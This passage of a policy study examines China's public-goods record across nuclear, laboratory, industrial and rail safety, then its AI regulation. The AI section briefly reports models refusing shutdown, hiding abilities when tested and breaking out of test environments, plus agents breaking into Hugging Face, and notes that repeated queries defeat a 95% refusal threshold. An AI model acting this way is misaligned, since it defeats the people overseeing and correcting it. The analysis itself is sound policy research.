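City residents could see smog, but a badly run reactor or laboratory looks much like a safe one until something goes wrong. If public pressure explains China's cleaner air, the state should be much less careful about hazards that few people notice. Its record on these hazards is mixed. China has had no known serious nuclear accident, but pathogens have escaped from its laboratories and vaccine plants, and explosions in its warehouses and chemical works have killed hundreds of people.

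### The nuclear regulator

The National Nuclear Safety Administration, founded in 1984, licenses and inspects China's civil reactors. It belongs to the environment ministry, while a separate energy administration plans new plants. In 2016, according to UN News, reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency said a new law should separate the regulator from organisations that could unduly influence it. The legislature passed a Nuclear Safety Law in September 2017. But a law cannot make the regulator independent of the Communist Party, which appoints both its head and the heads of the state-owned nuclear companies.

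In July 2025 a team of 24 reviewed the regulator again. The IAEA (2025) reported that the team's leader, a former chief nuclear inspector of the United Kingdom, called the regulator "strong, competent and trusted". But the number of operating reactors had grown from 32 to 59 since the 2016 review, and the team and its hosts discussed a shortage of regulatory staff. The team also recommended fairly basic improvements, including a documented process for planning inspections and a programme for checking safety culture at nuclear sites.

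These reviews are good evidence that China has a competent regulator, but weaker evidence that the regulator can overrule a powerful company. China invites the reviewers, who stay for about two weeks, and in 2025 they watched inspectors at work in only seven places. The IAEA (2010) described an earlier visit as a peer review, "not an inspection, nor an audit".

### The pause after Fukushima

On 16 March 2011, five days after a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the State Council stopped approving new reactors and ordered inspections of existing ones. It cautiously resumed approvals in late 2012, with stricter safety standards, but approved no new commercial reactors between 2016 and 2018. Caution, surplus electricity and years of delays at China's first American-designed reactors all contributed to this second gap.

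Partly because of these delays, China missed its targets of 58 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020 and 70 by 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting in the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026), which also cites supply problems after the pandemic. Capacity was about 62 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the target for 2030 is 110.

The State Council approved ten reactors in April 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Ten new reactors approved in China*, and another eight on 31 July 2026. China now has 120 reactors in operation, under construction or approved, according to ABC Color's *China aprueba ocho nuevos reactores nucleares por 23.700 millones de dólares* (2026), which cites official figures. The regulator will therefore have to supervise about twice as many operating reactors as in 2025.

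The government has been more cautious about inland plants. Before Fukushima, state companies began preparing sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi provinces, where the reactors would have drawn cooling water from the Yangtze basin. Wangjiang, a county across the river from the Jiangxi site, objected that the developers had understated the number of people nearby. The companies had spent billions of yuan, but all three projects are still on hold. The four sites approved in July 2026 are in coastal provinces (Caixin, *Beijing Clears Eight New Reactors as China Accelerates Nuclear Buildout*, 2026).

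Reactor safety in general is only a weak anomaly for selectorate theory. A new reactor costs about 20 billion yuan, so replacing the 59 running in 2025 would cost nearly 1.2 trillion, and an accident at one could force the others to close. Even a selfish ruler would want to protect that investment. The restraint on inland plants is a somewhat stronger anomaly, because state companies lost money and much of the benefit goes to people along the Yangtze who have no say in choosing the leadership. But the river also supplies drinking water to Shanghai, where many influential people live.

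Public pressure has also had some effect. In July 2013 more than a thousand people marched against a planned uranium-processing plant in Jiangmen, Guangdong, and the local government cancelled the project within days. Residents can block a new site, as they did here, but they have much less influence on how carefully a company runs an existing one.

### How safe are the reactors?

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 0, for events with no safety significance, to 7, the level of Chernobyl and Fukushima. The Chinese government (2019) reported no events at level 2 or above in 2017. The head of the regulator says in *China safely expands nuclear power capacity* (Hou, 2026) that the safety performance of China's reactors has stayed at "world-leading levels".

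The lack of a serious accident at China's reactors is weak evidence that they are safe. Commercial reactors worldwide have had three major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per roughly 6,700 reactor-years. China's reactors have accumulated about 700. At the world average accident rate, they would have had about a 90% chance of avoiding a major accident so far. With 120 reactors running, the same rate would mean a major accident about every 56 years.

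Minor events are more informative because there are enough of them to show a trend. Chinese operators must report them to the regulator, and some reports reach the public. According to the Macau Daily Times article *Authorities report a Level 0 incident at Ling Ao Nuclear Power Plant*, Guangdong's authorities issued a notice about a level 0 event after workers at the Shenzhen plant left a valve open in November 2024, and Macau's police passed it on.

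The operator of the Taishan plant, also in Guangdong, was less open about a problem in 2021. In June CNN reported that Framatome, the French supplier of the reactor technology, had asked the US government for permission to help with it. Two days later the Chinese regulator said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged casings and that no radiation had leaked outside. Électricité de France, which owns part of the plant, said it would have shut down such a reactor in France. The Chinese operator shut down the Taishan reactor at the end of July. The damage was probably not dangerous, but the public learned of it because a foreign company was involved.

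China also reports to other governments under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty whose members review one another's programmes. According to the summary in the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen, China was one of 11 members that submitted their national reports after the deadline for the 2026 meeting, and another 13 submitted none.

### SARS escapes in Beijing

In 2004, less than a year after China contained SARS, the virus escaped from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, part of the China CDC. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February a doctoral student failed to inactivate a sample properly and contaminated an electron microscope room. He and another student fell ill. The institute had been using an inactivation solution that nobody had verified.

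A third student, who did not work with SARS, caught it in March and travelled home by train while sick. Her mother caught it while nursing her and died. A hospital nurse who had treated the student infected five more people. In April, a researcher at the institute also caught the virus. The authorities then quarantined at least 747 people and stopped the outbreak at 11 known cases, including the two in February.

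Both of the February patients had been in hospital, but the first joint report by China and the World Health Organization did not mention them. Dhawan and colleagues suggest that the institute may not have disclosed the cases. If the institute had investigated them promptly, it might have prevented the later infections. The director of the China CDC resigned over the outbreak, and in November 2004 the State Council issued safety regulations for laboratories that handle pathogens.

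### The Lanzhou leak

In July and August 2019, a state-owned factory in Lanzhou, in north-western China, used expired disinfectant while making animal vaccines against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can cause lasting fever and joint pain. As a result, live bacteria escaped in the factory's waste gas and drifted towards a veterinary research institute.

Nobody noticed until two students at the institute tested positive in late November. By 25 December, 181 of the 671 people tested there had antibodies, though only one had symptoms, according to *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*. By November 2020 the city had tested 68,571 residents and found antibodies in 10,528, or 15%. The factory lost its vaccine licence, and 3,244 people signed compensation agreements. The authorities did not publish details of the patients' illnesses,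 so it is hard to know how many became seriously ill.

In December 2020, brucellosis broke out at another vaccine company, in Chongqing. Dhawan et al. report that 61 workers tested positive, nearly 44% of the staff. *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine* describes workers unsealing live bacteria in the open without protective covers. Evidently, a notorious accident a year earlier had not led every manufacturer to enforce basic precautions.

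Such failures also happen in democracies. *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* describes a similar outbreak at a Spanish vaccine factory in the 1980s, which started with faulty ventilation but infected only workers. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British research site through drains that managers knew were damaged.

### The Biosecurity Law

China's Biosecurity Law took effect on 15 April 2021. Under the law, only laboratories with high safety ratings may experiment on the most dangerous pathogens, and they need approval from provincial or national authorities. The law also punishes hospitals and laboratories that conceal infectious diseases, and sets fines of at least 1 million yuan for prohibited biotechnology work. The National Health Commission revised its list of pathogens and the precautions for each in 2023, and the State Council amended the 2004 regulations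 at the end of 2024.

Health and agriculture departments must inspect the laboratories they supervise, but inspections are weak evidence that technicians replace old disinfectant. The factories in Lanzhou and Chongqing already had safety rules to follow. Both outbreaks began before the new law took effect, so they are evidence of poor enforcement in the past, not of the law's failure.

A lack of known escapes since 2021 would not prove that the law works either. The authorities in Beijing and Lanzhou learned of infections, or disclosed them, only after long delays, and an escape that causes few symptoms may never be detected.

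### Quotas on accidental deaths

Workplace accidents are common enough that researchers can study enforcement statistically. By the official count, nearly 7,000 people died in China's coal mines in 2002. In 2004 the central government gave each province "death ceilings", annual limits on accidental deaths in categories such as mining, fires and road traffic. Officials could be denied promotion if deaths exceeded a ceiling.

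Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the number of deaths each province reported with its ceiling. Officials can influence safety but cannot control accidents precisely, so if the ceiling is 100 deaths, honest totals of 102 should be nearly as common as totals of 98. But in every category, far fewer provinces reported totals just above the ceiling than just below it. Some officials seem to have adjusted the figures once they got close to the ceiling.

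Officials could sometimes keep a death from counting toward their quota without hiding the body. Traffic police, for example, count a death only if the victim dies within seven days of the crash.

The ceilings may still have saved lives. Fisman and Wang found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also tied city officials' careers to safety. Since the same incentives encouraged false reporting, some of the difference may not be real. Reported coal mine deaths had fallen to about 230 by 2020. Officials probably did not fake the whole long-term improvement, because concealing thousands of dead miners every year would have been very difficult. The state had closed many small, dangerous mines, and large mines had replaced much manual work with machinery.

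Political connections also weaken enforcement. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang 2015) found that companies with a former senior official among their top executives had worker death rates two to three times as high as other companies, and that safety inspectors visited them rarely, if at all. After fatal accidents, the connected companies' share prices fell and their well-connected executives often left. Fisman and Wang conclude that connections did more to help companies avoid the cost of following the rules than to help them escape punishment after an accident.

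Exemption from inspection is a private good for company owners and their friends in government, while workers bear the risk. This evidence for selectorate theory is stronger than the evidence against it from China's nuclear record.

### The Wenzhou crash and the Tianjin explosion

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into another that had stopped on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing forty people. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment that had a serious design flaw, and the equipment then showed a green light for an occupied stretch of track. Workers began burying part of the wreckage the next day, and many people suspected a cover-up. Rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive after officials had declared the search over. Millions of angry posts appeared on Weibo, and propaganda officials ordered newspapers to limit their coverage.

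The railway ministry had run the trains, built the lines and regulated safety. It had also expanded the network very quickly under Liu Zhijun, a minister later convicted of bribery. After the crash the government cut the top speed from 350 to 300 km/h, suspended approvals of new lines and ordered safety checks. Investigators blamed the signal design and poor management, and the government disciplined 54 people. In 2013 it abolished the ministry and gave its operating and regulatory duties to separate organisations.

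The explosion in the port of Tianjin on 12 August 2015 was much deadlier. It killed 165 people and left eight missing. Ruihai, a private logistics company, had stored far more dangerous chemicals than its permits allowed. Nitrocellulose caught fire in a container, and about 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate then exploded. Most of the dead were firefighters and police officers. The nearest homes were about 600 metres away, although the rules required 1,000.

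One of Ruihai's owners was the son of a former police chief at the port. He and his partner hid their shares under other people's names and used their connections to obtain approvals. For several months the company handled hazardous goods without a valid licence. In 2016 courts convicted 49 people, including 25 officials. The owners had made money from cutting corners, but they could never have paid for the direct losses, which investigators put at 6.9 billion yuan, roughly 69 times the company's registered capital.

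The central government ordered nationwide inspections of chemical sites. Yet in March 2019 an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, killed 78 people. The plant had stored hazardous waste illegally for years, and inspectors had penalised it repeatedly, but it remained unsafe.

### Why some hazards get better control

| Hazard | Operators | Main safety authority | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
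| Nuclear plants | Four state-owned groups | National regulator | No known serious accident |
| High-speed railways since 2013 | One national company | National regulator, separate from the operator | No crash comparable to Wenzhou |
| Laboratories and vaccine plants | Many public institutes and companies | Health and agriculture departments | Repeated escapes, some disclosed late |
| Mines, chemical plants and warehouses | Thousands of state-owned and private companies | Mostly local governments | Far fewer reported deaths, but continuing disasters |

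Supervision is easier when there are few operators, but state ownership is not enough to ensure safety. The state owned both the Lanzhou vaccine factory and the railways at the time of the Wenzhou train crash.

Foreign standards probably made China's nuclear industry safer. China bought early reactors from France, Canada, Russia and the United States, along with training and safety procedures, and it now wants to sell its own designs to foreign customers. Its nuclear companies also belong to an international association whose members inspect one another's plants. A chemical warehouse that serves a local port has no foreign customers to satisfy.

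National attention matters because Beijing has a limited number of inspectors. It can monitor every reactor, but it depends on local governments to find chemicals stored illegally among thousands of warehouses. It also has more to lose from a nuclear accident, which could stop the whole programme, as Fukushima did for a time. Compensation probably matters less, since rules from 2007 capped a nuclear operator's liability at 300 million yuan.

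The greatest difference may be what local officials gain from concealing a problem. A county leader who closes a dangerous mine loses tax revenue and perhaps favours from its owner, while hiding a death there may protect his chances of promotion. He may want a nuclear plant for similar reasons, but he does not license or inspect it. A large release of radiation would also set off monitors in Hong Kong, South Korea or Japan, so neither he nor the operator could expect to hide it.

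These advantages tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. The railways come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because the trains stayed state-owned when the government separated the regulator from the operator. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the government had already lowered speeds and fixed the signals, and crashes as bad as Wenzhou are rare in any country with high-speed trains.

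## Comparing the explanations across the cases

Most explanations for China's public goods can account for a railway between two rich cities, so such railways provide little evidence about which explanation is right. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more useful. The comparison should also include two explanations from economics, one based on the ruler's share of national income and the other on the balance of power among social groups.

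### The ruler's share of the economy

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) explains why people who paid heavy taxes to Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, preferred him to roving bandits. Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything, while a bandit who stays takes a share each year and so gains when people produce more. He calls this stake an "encompassing interest".

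Suppose a ruler collects a third of any increase in national income. He will spend on public goods until the last yuan spent raises national income by three yuan, because one of those three comes back to him. If his share is s, he stops when the last yuan adds 1/s yuan.

Under this rule, a selfish ruler builds less than the country needs. A road that costs 100 million yuan and adds 200 million to national income is worth building, but he receives only a third of the added income, or 67 million. China seems to have built too much, since costs exceeded benefits in more than half of the road and rail projects that Ansar and his co-authors could check. A farmer's pension would satisfy the rule only if it added three yuan to national income for every yuan paid, which is very unlikely.

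Supporters who own businesses have a larger stake in economic growth. If the ruling group receives a third of any extra income through taxes and another sixth through its companies, its share is one half, and it gains from spending until the last yuan spent adds only two yuan of income. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove a related result for democracies, where a majority that earns its living in the market redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. Zang (2010), in *Why Are the Elite in China Motivated to Promote Growth?*, applies the ownership argument to China, where the state claims to own the country's wealth and the leaders expect to be in power long enough to benefit from growth.

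### A strong ruler and evenly matched groups

In *Political Equality, Coalition Formation, and Economic Performance in Autocracies*, Yao (2018) models how a ruling coalition forms. The autocrat distributes resources, such as credit and licences, among social groups. Each additional unit raises a group's output by less than the last, so he can collect more by spreading the resources widely. Groups already in the coalition want to keep others out because newcomers reduce their share.

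Let v₀ be the autocrat's power and vᵢ the power of group i. If groups can bribe one another, a coalition holds together only when

v₀ ≥ |vᵢ − vₖ|

for every pair of its members. The autocrat can then side with a group that the others want to expel and defeat any single group trying to keep its place. In one of Yao's examples, an autocrat with power 10 faces groups with powers 30, 30, 25, 3, 3 and 3. The three strong groups share the coalition. If the powers are 30, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, the strongest group captures him. When all the groups are evenly matched, they can all belong, and Yao calls the government "disinterested". If the autocrat is stronger than all of them together, nobody can constrain him and the model no longer applies.

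Yao's best evidence is the Nationalist Party's land policy. A 1930 law capped farm rents at 37.5% of the harvest, but the party largely failed to enforce it on the mainland, where landlords ran many local governments and many army officers came from wealthy rural families. The party did carry out land reform on Taiwan, where it had no obligations to the landlords. In mainland China, Mao's campaigns had left no strong social class by 1978. Between 1995 and 2005, the Communist Party was able to let nearly 50 million state-company workers lose their jobs, although workers were officially its base.

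The model concerns resources that help groups produce more, so it does not explain why an autocrat would support people who produce little. It also assumes that no group can replace the autocrat, whereas selectorate theory centers on that threat. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu 2007) instead predicts good policy where insiders can dismiss a poor leader without losing their own power. China's party elders dismissed two general secretaries and stayed in power, but they did so over student protests rather than poor economic results, and nobody removed Mao after the famine.

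### How the explanations score

In the table, "yes" means that an explanation accounts for what the government did, whom it did it for and roughly when. "Part" means that it accounts for some of these, and "no" means that it accounts for none of them or predicts the opposite. "Means" is used for an explanation that covers how officials carried out a policy but not why leaders wanted it. These are judgements, and some of the "part" entries could reasonably be different.

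| Explanation | East Asian neighbours | Famine, then none | Roads and railways | Growth and poverty | Farmers' pensions | COVID-19 | Clean air | Uneven safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W is larger than measured | Part | No | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | No |
| W is large in absolute numbers | No | No | Part | No | No | Part | Part | No |
| Composition of the coalition | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Part |
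| Revolution constraint | Part | Part | No | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Part |
| Performance legitimacy | Part | No | Part | Part | Part | Part | Yes | No |
| Encompassing interest | Part | Part | Part | Yes | No | Part | No | Part |
| Strong ruler, evenly matched groups | Part | No | Part | Yes | No | No | Part | No |
| Cadre evaluation | No | Means | Means | Means | Means | Means | Means | Means |
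| Rents or tiered benefits | Part | No | Part | No | Part | No | No | Yes |

The famine is the hardest case for Yao's model. By 1958 the party had eliminated landlords and private capitalists, and Mao led a strong party in a very equal society, so the model predicts good policy. Yao could answer that Mao was stronger than all other groups combined, which would put him outside the model, but Yao would need to show this without looking at the results. Encompassing interest also fails to explain 1958, since the state controlled nearly the whole economy and Mao's stake in it could hardly have been larger. Olson assumes that the ruler knows what will raise output, but Mao did not know this.

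Singapore counts against the argument from absolute numbers. It had about three million people in the 1990s and housed most of them in government-built flats, so a government does not need a huge population to provide goods to most of its people.

No explanation gets a "yes" for farmers' pensions. The revolution constraint looks less promising once one compares the pensions with China's response to people it clearly did fear. Gallagher and Hanson report that state companies laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001. Officials often paid striking workers the wages and pensions they were owed while arresting the organisers, and the government expanded unemployment insurance and minimum-income payments. The government was acting under pressure and concentrated on people who could cause trouble, whereas farmers' pensions went to old people everywhere, who had not protested for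 them.

The clean air campaign counts against the encompassing interest explanation because closing factories cost revenue and many of the people who gained most were too old to work. It does not distinguish performance legitimacy from the revolution constraint, because the city residents whose approval the government wanted were also the most able to protest.

### Motive and capacity

Cadre evaluation can serve almost any aim leaders choose. Gallagher and Hanson describe how reformist leaders wrote their goals into the evaluation system, making economic growth and foreign investment the two main measures of a local official's success. The reformers' motives therefore came first, and the evaluation system spread them through the bureaucracy.

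Gallagher and Hanson also suggest that most authoritarian governments may try to balance public goods with repression, but that perhaps only a few have the institutions to do it efficiently. China's leaders would then share the aims of most authoritarian leaders but be unusually able to achieve them. North Korea is a problem for this view, because its state was also capable but still put the army and heavy industry first.

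State capacity can still affect leaders' motive to provide public goods by making those goods cheaper. If efficient officials cut the price p in the worked example from 1,000,000 to 100,000, the public good's share of spending rises from 9% to 50% for a coalition of 100,000, but only from 0.5% to 4.8% for a coalition of 5,000. Efficiency would therefore explain more provision than selectorate theory at first seems to predict, but not a large budget for farmers.

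### Which explanations came before the outcome

Olson wrote in 1993 that a strong dictator with unusually good policies can produce very fast growth, but only for one or two dictators' rule. China's growth has continued under Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping. Olson's reasoning may be sounder than his forecast, because the forecast rested on autocracies being unable to guarantee an orderly succession, and the Communist Party managed one in 2002 and again in 2012. Xi's third term has made the next succession less certain, so that succession will be a better test of Olson's reasoning.

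Acemoglu and Robinson set out the revolution constraint in 2006, before China introduced rural pensions or declared war on pollution. But predicting either policy would have required knowing how much damage a revolution would do and how well people could organise, which nobody had measured.

The distinction Bueno de Mesquita and Downs drew in 2005 between coordination goods and other public goods has held up better, for example in the campaign against smog. But Gallagher and Hanson point out that the 2005 essay explains China's success without mentioning the selectorate or the winning coalition.

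Researchers proposed most of the other explanations after the outcomes were known. Yao chose three cases he knew well to "validate" his model, and says he knows of no data that measure the distribution of political power. Arguments about the composition of the coalition have the same weakness. Researchers could correct it by recording the careers of new Central Committee members after each party congress and using them to predict the next budgets. The claim that W is larger than it looks is even weaker if experts infer the coalition's size from the benefits a government provides, because those benefits are what W is supposed to explain.

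Zang objects that performance legitimacy cannot explain how China's leaders behaved before 1978. Defenders of this explanation can reply that victory in the revolution gave Mao another claim to rule, which his successors could not rely on forever. That is plausible, but it yields a prediction only if someone can say in advance when the revolutionary claim will stop giving leaders legitimacy.

### Conditions that recur

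China's government has tended to provide public goods well when people could see the harm, officials could measure the result, the central leadership got the credit, the elite shared the benefit, coalition members lost little, and leaders had truthful information. Each condition helps explain some cases, but most have clear exceptions.

Visible harm helps explain why the government acted on smog sooner than on contaminated soil. But China's nuclear regulation seems fairly competent even though residents cannot see whether a reactor's operator is careful. The money invested in reactors is a better explanation for that competence.

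Measurement is useful only if someone can check the numbers independently of the officials being evaluated. Grain is as easy to weigh as PM2.5 is to monitor, but officials still reported false harvest figures in 1958.

Leaders may have found social benefits more attractive because people tend to credit Beijing for them. Preventing famine earns little credit because people don't notice a famine that did not happen, yet the party has done it for more than sixty years. The wish for credit can also do harm, as when pride made zero-COVID hard to abandon.

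Shared benefits cannot explain farmers' pensions or rebuilt houses in mountain villages. They were also not enough to produce quick action on smog, which the leaders had breathed for years.

The most consistent condition is that provision does little harm to coalition members. Even the factory closures hurt hardly anyone whose support the general secretary needs. The closest thing to an exception is the reduction in cheap land sales to firms linked to Politburo members, though the anti-corruption campaign behind it also removed Xi's rivals. Little harm to the coalition is not sufficient for provision, since the government did not warn the public about SARS in January 2003 even though a warning would have done coalition members very little harm. Selectorate theory would also predict this condition, so the cases support part of the theory's reasoning even where the amount of provision does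 not.

The famine and the early days in Wuhan show how much damage false information can do. But the poverty campaign made progress despite faulty registers, so leaders can sometimes manage with rough information if they have the resources to correct mistakes. In Gilli and Li's (2021) model, a dictator can make worse choices when others know more about him, because he gains nothing by imitating a good ruler if everyone already knows he is a bad one. That does not make it less useful for him to know the true size of the harvest.

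These conditions were drawn from the cases themselves, so checking them against those cases is a weak test. Six conditions, each present or absent, have 64 possible combinations, far more than the number of cases. Several of the conditions also tend to occur together, as visibility and measurement did once cities published hourly PM2.5 readings.

### Whether selectorate theory describes an average

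Defenders of selectorate theory can accept all this and reply that the theory describes what rulers with small coalitions usually do. Its founders' wording often supports this reading. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim that leaders emphasize effective policy more as the winning coalition grows, which is a claim about relative emphasis and sets no minimum level of effective policy for any one country. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita writes that good policy is bad politics under "many" nondemocratic systems. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk about the theory, has a stronger subtitle, "Why Bad Policy is Almost Always Good Politics", but the speaker says only "often".

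The Chinese case alone is not enough to refute a claim about averages, because China is one country among more than 180 and people study it partly because it did so well. It also provides little evidence about the effect of changing W, because China's W has hardly changed. Wong's comparison of Hong Kong and Singapore is more useful for that question, despite its problems, because Hong Kong's coalition grew.

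Growth over several decades can show whether an exception is likely to be luck. Yao reports that between 1960 and 2010 autocracies grew by 1.5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points. China's output per head grew by 8.4% a year between 1978 and 2019. If the standard deviation describes growth in single years, one year at 8.4% is ordinary, less than one standard deviation above the autocratic average. But if each year were an independent draw, the standard deviation of a 41-year average would be only 7.3/√41, or about 1.1 points, and China would be about six standard deviations above the average. The best of a hundred typical autocracies would be expected to be only about 2.5 standard deviations above it.

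This calculation overstates how unusual China is, because good years tend to follow good years and some countries grow faster than others for long periods. It also concerns growth, which is easier to explain than pensions for farmers. Still, random variation around a common average does not explain four decades of results well. Something other than coalition size must have set China apart for most of that time.

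A persistent exception also matters because selectorate theory derives its prediction about the average autocracy from the choices of individual rulers. If successive Chinese leaders funded insurance and pensions for people outside the coalition, they must have had reasons that the basic model leaves out, even if most other autocrats behave as it predicts. The average is a sensible starting point for a small dictatorship about which little is known, but decades of evidence about what China's leaders have funded are a better guide to China.

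## China's measures against AI risk

China's government has regulated artificial intelligence closely since 2023, but most of its binding rules concern what chatbots say and how they treat their users. Officials have also warned that people could lose control of AI systems, but so far they have addressed that danger mainly through guidance.

The harms fall into four groups:

- political content that the party wants to suppress
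- fraud and social harm, such as fake videos, emotional dependence on chatbots and lost jobs
- misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for making weapons, including biological ones
- loss of human control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it

Measures against the last two risks come closest to providing AI risk reduction as a public good. Censorship mainly protects the rulers, so it isn't evidence that they are willing to make sacrifices for everyone's safety.

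### Binding rules for chatbots

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must keep its answers in line with "core socialist values", protect personal data and prevent discrimination. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

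Companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished these rules (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). The government can therefore delay commercial products. But the rules do not cover models that a company develops and uses internally, so they would not apply to a model that escaped during testing.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard that sets basic safety requirements for these services. An earlier version, from 2024, required companies to ask their models at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. The questions covered 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer.

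That may be strict enough for political questions, but it would be a weak safeguard against weapons. If a model answers a forbidden question 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 14 times has a better than even chance of getting an answer. A 2023 draft of the requirements also urged caution about systems that could deceive people or copy themselves, but set no test for either.

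Other binding rules deal with fraud and social harm. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images and video. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 posts and other items.

Rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner, took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if a user talked of suicide. The CAC has also drafted a cyberbullying law that covers abuse carried out with AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the industry ministry has proposed barring humanoid robots from making users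 emotionally dependent.

### Warnings about catastrophic risk

The main official account of AI's dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, publishes it under the CAC's guidance. The first version came out in September 2024, and SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) reproduces it in English. In that version, TC260 wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and could then compete with humans for control.

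The 2025 revision was more specific. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe new passages on lost jobs, terrorists learning from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and criminals adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. TC260 proposed keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and installing "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. For flaws spreading from open-weight models, it proposed only strengthening assessment, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

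TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes actual cases in which models refused to shut down, hid their abilities once they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into outside systems to improve their scores. The last example resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TC260 also warns that AI may be starting to improve itself and calls for work on shared norms against catastrophic risk.

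The same document makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among AI's safety risks, because they could cut China off from chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026) notes that the list also includes threats to the state's ideology. The article also describes the new advice on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under this advice, each agent should have its own identity and only the access it needs, and a person should approve risky actions.

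Chinese legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that companies do not have to follow version 3.0 of the framework, but regulators may use it as a benchmark. Earlier guidance has become binding fairly quickly. For example, the labelling standard took effect about a year after the first framework.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. He also said that AI could be an international public good. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, include an article that commits the state to strengthening AI risk assessment and supervision and to supporting AI research, data and computing power. The article gives developers no specific safety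 duties.

China's first binding rules on loss of control are most likely to cover AI agents. In a May 2026 policy, the CAC and two other agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. In November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, announced faster work on AI legislation covering everything from development to use. He said developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*.

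| Measure | Main harm addressed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Political content | Binding |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Fraud and deception | Binding |
| Incident reporting rules (2025) | Cyberattacks | Binding, but companies report to the authorities, not the public |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments (2026) | AI risk in general | In force, without specific duties for AI developers |
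| Rules on human-like AI (2026) | Emotional dependence and self-harm | Binding |
| Policy on AI agents (2026) | Cyber misuse and loss of control | Government policy, with a mandatory standard in preparation |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024–2026) | All four groups | Guidance |
| Humanoid robot standard (2026) | Emotional dependence | Proposal |

### Tests, staff and money

China's testing for catastrophic AI risks is still at an early stage. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that its system for evaluating such risks lagged behind America's. In July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and false answers as examples of what the benchmark addresses, and neither is a catastrophic risk.

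The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China abroad and was not set up to test models at home. Some of its members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, the laboratory and the research group Concordia AI published a framework with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

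Companies disclose much less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine had one by the day of release. Companies may have tested more models privately. Many of the 857 were probably too weak to be very dangerous, so these figures do not show how carefully developers treat their most capable models.

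In 2025 the Chinese state set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, and Bank of America estimated that government programmes would account for about 400 billion yuan of AI investment that year. The government publishes no comparable figure for AI safety. Some safety work is included in the budgets of universities and regulators, but spending on a similar scale would be hard to miss.

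### Support for AI adoption

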